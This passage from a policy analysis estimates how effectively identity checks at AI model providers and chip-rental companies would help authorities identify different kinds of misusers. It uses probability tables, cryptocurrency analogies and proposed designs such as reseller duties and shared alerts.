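The table replaces the illustrative numbers with a middle value and a range for each input. An inferred value is based on a count of something similar, usually in cryptocurrency. The other values are guessed, without any count to base them on. None of the values is measured, because AI providers haven't published the necessary counts.

| Input | Careless | Assisted | Sophisticated |
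|---|---|---|---|
| q: uses a covered provider | 0.9 (0.8–0.95), guessed | 0.6 (0.4–0.8), inferred | 0.5 (0.3–0.8), inferred |
| d: misuse noticed | 0.3 (0.1–0.6), guessed | 0.25 (0.1–0.5), guessed | 0.3 (0.1–0.5), guessed |
| v without an identity check | 0.65 (0.5–0.8), inferred | 0.15 (0.05–0.3), inferred | 0.05 (0.01–0.15), inferred |
| v with an identity check | 0.9 (0.8–0.95), inferred | 0.2 (0.1–0.4), inferred | 0.05 (0.01–0.15), inferred |
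| r: someone acts | 0.1 (0.02–0.3), inferred | 0.1 (0.02–0.3), inferred | 0.3 (0.1–0.6), guessed |
| **Result without a check** | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Result with a check** | 2.4% (0.1–16%) | 0.3% (0.01–5%) | 0.2% (0.003–4%) |

The ends of the ranges in the last row are extreme cases, since they require every input to be at its lowest or highest at once. The difference between the assisted and sophisticated results is too small to be meaningful.

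Careless misusers mostly use the best-known chatbots, so their q is high. An assisted misuser who buys from a reseller may not reach a covered provider at all. In one test, 11 of the 24 reseller connections did not seem to lead to the advertised model. For sophisticated misusers, the nearest evidence comes from Tornado Cash. At least 42 percent of the ether that went from there to 16 exchanges went to exchanges without identity checks. But the Chinese laboratories and the state-sponsored hackers in Anthropic's reports chose Claude despite the risk of detection, presumably because it was better than what they could use freely.

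The values for d are the least well supported in the table. Providers count the misusers they catch, but nobody has data showing how many they miss, like the seized servers that showed how many addresses Chainalysis had missed. Even though blockchain tracing is a mature technology, Chainalysis's coverage ranged from about 25 to 95 percent, depending on the service.

The evidence for v is better. A careless misuser who shows no document still usually leaves a payment card, a phone number or a home internet connection that can be traced. A document check should still help, because some careless misusers use free accounts on shared connections, and internet providers delete old records. Between a quarter and half of mixer customers left a usable lead in the mixer's records, which might suggest a similar v for assisted misusers. But a reseller's customer leaves many of those leads with the reseller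 rather than the AI company. A document check adds the name of the person who took it, who may not know who bought the account.

For sophisticated misusers, the evidence comes from 28 published misuse cases in which providers named nobody publicly. In two of them, Anthropic connected requests to particular people at the Chinese laboratories, so it could probably have named somebody in about 7 percent of the cases. It made both connections using technical details of the requests, so the table shows no improvement in v from an identity check.

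Because r is low for careless misusers, the check seldom changes the outcome for them. Raising v from 0.65 to 0.9 identifies about seven more of them per 1,000. The same improvement helps much more when the police are already investigating a serious crime and know which provider the suspect used. The first two steps are then certain and r is close to 1, so the chance of getting a name rises from about 65 to 90 percent.

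### Which input matters most

Doubling any one of the four inputs doubles the result, so the input that can grow by the largest factor can raise the result the most. The next table shows how many times larger each result would be if one input were perfect and the others stayed at their middle values for the case with an identity check.

| Perfect input | Careless | Assisted | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
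| q | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| d | 3.3 times | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| v | 1.1 times | 5 times | 20 times |
| r | 10 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |

For careless misusers, r matters most and d comes second. An identity check already raises v close to its maximum, so a perfect passport scanner would barely help. The uncertainty follows the same order, with a plausible range that spans a factor of 15 for r but only about 1.2 for v. Counting how many misuse reports lead to an arrest or a lawsuit is therefore the best first step toward a better estimate.

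For sophisticated misusers, v could rise by far the most, but checking customers' documents is a poor way to raise it. Investigators have done better by studying people's habits, such as when they work and what they ask for.

Identity checks can also lower q by driving people to other services. For careless misusers, the check raises v from 0.65 to 0.9, so authorities would still identify more of them unless it drove away more than 28 percent (1 − 0.65/0.9) of those who would otherwise have used a covered provider. For assisted misusers, the limit is 25 percent. For sophisticated misusers, it is zero, because the check doesn't raise v and can only reduce the number a provider might have noticed.

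### Estimates for rented chips

Small rentals and large clusters need separate estimates. For small orders, the table assumes a broad identity rule like the one Commerce proposed in 2024 but never finalized. The last column covers a front company that rents a large cluster for a user who couldn't lawfully rent it. In that column, "the true person" means the organization that uses the chips. Most of the values are guesses, so they have no ranges and could be several times too high or too low.

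| Input | Careless, a few chips | Assisted, a few chips | Front company, large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.7, guessed | 0.5, guessed | 0.6, guessed |
| d | 0.05, guessed | 0.05, guessed | 0.4, guessed |
| v, checking the customer only | 0.9, inferred | 0.2, inferred | 0.1, inferred |
| v, checking the parent too | Not relevant | Not relevant | 0.3, inferred |
| r | 0.1, inferred | 0.1, inferred | 0.5, guessed |
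| **Result** | 0.3% | 0.05% | 1.2%, or 3.6% with a parent check |

For orders of a few chips, the low value of d outweighs everything else. It is low because the provider can't look at the work and would mostly have to wait for a victim to complain. Checking identity on every small order would therefore affect many honest customers and identify very few misusers, unless providers got better at noticing misuse without reading customers' data.

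Large clusters have fewer customers, and governments care about them, so both d and r should be higher. The values of v are based on how easily researchers bought untraceable shell companies and on judgments by Avellar and Grunewald. They rate thorough know-your-customer checks as moderately effective at finding hidden owners, and simply comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business as less effective. That comparison might have stopped the Florida real estate company that bought AI chips, but a smuggler can easily register a company with a more suitable name.

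### Deterrence and blocking

The formula covers only identification. An identity check may do more good by making people give up or turning them away than by identifying them, and the results above don't include either effect.

Suppose 1,000 careless misusers use covered models. On the values above, the authorities act against about 20 of them if there is no check. Now suppose a check drives 200 of them away, of whom 100 give up and 100 switch to an open model. The authorities then act against about 22 of the remaining 800. The check has ended 100 people's misuse, but the authorities act against only two more people than before. Even if only ten people gave up and nobody switched, those ten would outnumber the seven extra people the authorities would act against.

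The number of misusers who would give up under know-your-customer rules is unknown, but the record from cryptocurrency suggests that it depends on the type of misuser. Deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 71 percent under sanctions, but hackers still laundered mainly through it after 47 of 60 large thefts. People with little at stake seem to leave first, so the rules may deter careless misusers, but honest users will leave too.

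An identity check blocks some types of misuser better than others. Careless misusers pass with their own passports, so the check blocks almost none of them until the provider notices the misuse and bans their accounts. After that, a check that recognizes the same person can keep them from returning. An assisted misuser with a fake ID would usually fail a good document check, but one who rents a real person would pass. The check most hinders anyone who needs accounts in bulk, because it makes each account several hundred times as expensive as a text-message code does, though a laboratory or an intelligence agency can afford that.

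For chips, the main purpose is blocking. The November 2026 export rule is meant to stop a Chinese company from getting the computing power, and punishing somebody after the company has trained its model would be a poor substitute. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat know-your-customer checks as a screen before export, and add that the checks can't monitor what happens later.

### Many small harms and a few large ones

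The best argument for identity checks is that careless misusers are numerous and easy to identify. A rule that catches people only when they are careless can still catch serious offenders. Roman Sterlingov ran a mixer for a decade after giving his name to an exchange, and police found at least 23 abused children through the users of Welcome to Video.

The main argument against relying on checks is that a few capable misusers may do most of the damage. If 10,000 careless misusers each cause $1,000 of harm and ten sophisticated ones each cause $10 million, the careless group causes $10 million in total and the sophisticated group $100 million. Preventing one percent of the sophisticated group's harm would then save $1 million, as much as preventing ten percent of the careless group's. Losses from cryptocurrency theft are similarly concentrated. The October 2026 theft from Binance alone makes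 up nearly half of the more than $13 billion in losses that Chainalysis attributes to suspected North Korean hacks since 2021.

Nobody has comparable figures for AI misuse, so we can't use this argument to decide how much to spend on identity checks. But it is a reason not to rely on them for protection from the worst cases. A government that fears a state-sponsored cyberattack should expect very little from a selfie check and put most of its effort into monitoring and into fixing vulnerable software.

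Better models could make evasion easier or harder. They make it easier by producing more convincing fake documents, faces and company records. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could even fake the live video from a data center inspection. A model could also advise an unskilled person on how to stay anonymous, although asking a covered provider for that advice leaves a record.

But better models also let unskilled people do more harm, which makes the careless group more important. Goemans and colleagues point to teams with few resources that have built AI systems for finding software vulnerabilities. These systems combine a model with other programs, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. Catching careless people becomes much more valuable if someone with no training and no sense of how to hide can carry out an attack that used to require a skilled group. This seems the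 stronger of the two effects for the next few years, because many people who gain a new ability won't have thought about hiding. It would weaken if ordinary software began hiding its users by default.

### Designs for the weak inputs

**Tiers by capability.** Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above a high threshold. A model provider can similarly ask for documents only when a customer wants the most dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI does for some security work. This limits the loss in q, since most people never reach the stricter tier, and it spares many honest users a check that might wrongly reject them.

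It is hard to decide where a tier should begin. A rule based on training alone can miss a model that makes up for less training by using more computing per answer. Ansari's paper on models in use describes an ability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training but might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers. A customer who runs a weaker model thousands of times on one problem might therefore belong in the stricter tier, so a provider should consider both the model's strength and how much the customer uses it.

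Thresholds also change how companies organize. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises data center operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to customers tied to China or Macau from the rest. That may be an honest way to comply, but an operator could also use it to keep each site under the limit. The rule counts linked sites together, so regulators will have to decide how much sites must share to count as linked.

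**Checks on parent companies.** In the estimates above, checking the customer's parent companies tripled the chance of identifying a front company's real user. Egan and Heim expect companies to have the necessary information because their banks already ask for it. Banks' duties are still changing. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed that financial institutions collect information to verify the owners of business customers, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

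Avellar and Grunewald recommend specialized software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies, and independent auditors who check that sellers use it. They also propose audits that compare the computing a cloud company has provided with what it has reported. Such audits would be valuable against a provider that behaves like Binance, because the auditor doesn't lose a sale by reporting a problem. The US government has no system for accrediting these auditors yet, and it would have to stop sellers from choosing the most lenient one.

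**Duties on resellers.** Resellers are the main reason v is so low for assisted misusers. A provider could require them to verify their customers and attach a different pseudonym to each customer's requests. The provider could then ban one customer without cutting off the rest, and the police could ask the reseller for the name behind the pseudonym. If this raised v from 0.2 to 0.4, the result for assisted misusers would double to 0.6 percent.

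That is still low, because the worst resellers would ignore the duty. In one study, individuals whose identities weren't transparent ran 15 of 17 unofficial services. The duty would work mainly by separating honest resellers from the others, so that a provider could close any account that resells access without permission. Chip sellers have the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors supplying many small resellers around the world. Under US export law, a manufacturer isn't responsible for a reseller's later sales unless the manufacturer knows about the diversion.

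**Shared alerts.** A misuser banned by one provider can move to another, and a customer can divide a large order among several. Sharing alerts among providers would raise d in both cases. With the cryptographic matching that Egan and Heim suggest, one provider could learn that another had banned the holder of a certain payment card without seeing any other customer's details. They also note that the US government has said well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to violate antitrust law.

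A shared list can also spread a mistake. If one company wrongly bans someone and four others copy the ban, that person loses access to most of the leading models. Companies should share the evidence for a ban, such as coordinated requests from linked accounts, and let each company decide for itself.

In five of the six cryptocurrency cases where an exchange's files helped, more than two years passed between the start of the crime and the arrests. In James Zhong's case, though, the useful transfer was only about a year old, so even a short retention period might have been enough. Under the international standard, exchanges should keep records for at least five years. An AI provider could keep names, payment details and a summary of flagged activity for that long, and delete passport images and ordinary conversations much sooner. This would preserve most of what an investigator needs to identify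 someone while leaving less for a thief to steal.

Longer logs help only if someone asks for them, so a duty to report a few serious kinds of misuse might do more. If it doubled r for careless misusers from 0.1 to 0.2, the authorities would act against 24 more of them per 1,000, over three times as many as the identity check adds. The two measures would work better together, because police can act more easily on a report with a verified name. But police would need enough staff to read the reports, and a broad duty could produce so many that urgent ones go unread, as alerts did at Coinbase.

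**Enforcement against providers.** All of these designs depend on companies applying them even when they lose business by doing so. Egan and Heim suggest paying whistleblowers, which suits this problem because Binance's employees knew what outside regulators took years to establish. For providers in other countries, Commerce has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the new chip rule. Stan reports that the possible penalties include import restrictions and new license requirements. Such pressure could raise q for chips, which come from a few manufacturers, but it would do little about an open model that millions of people have already downloaded.
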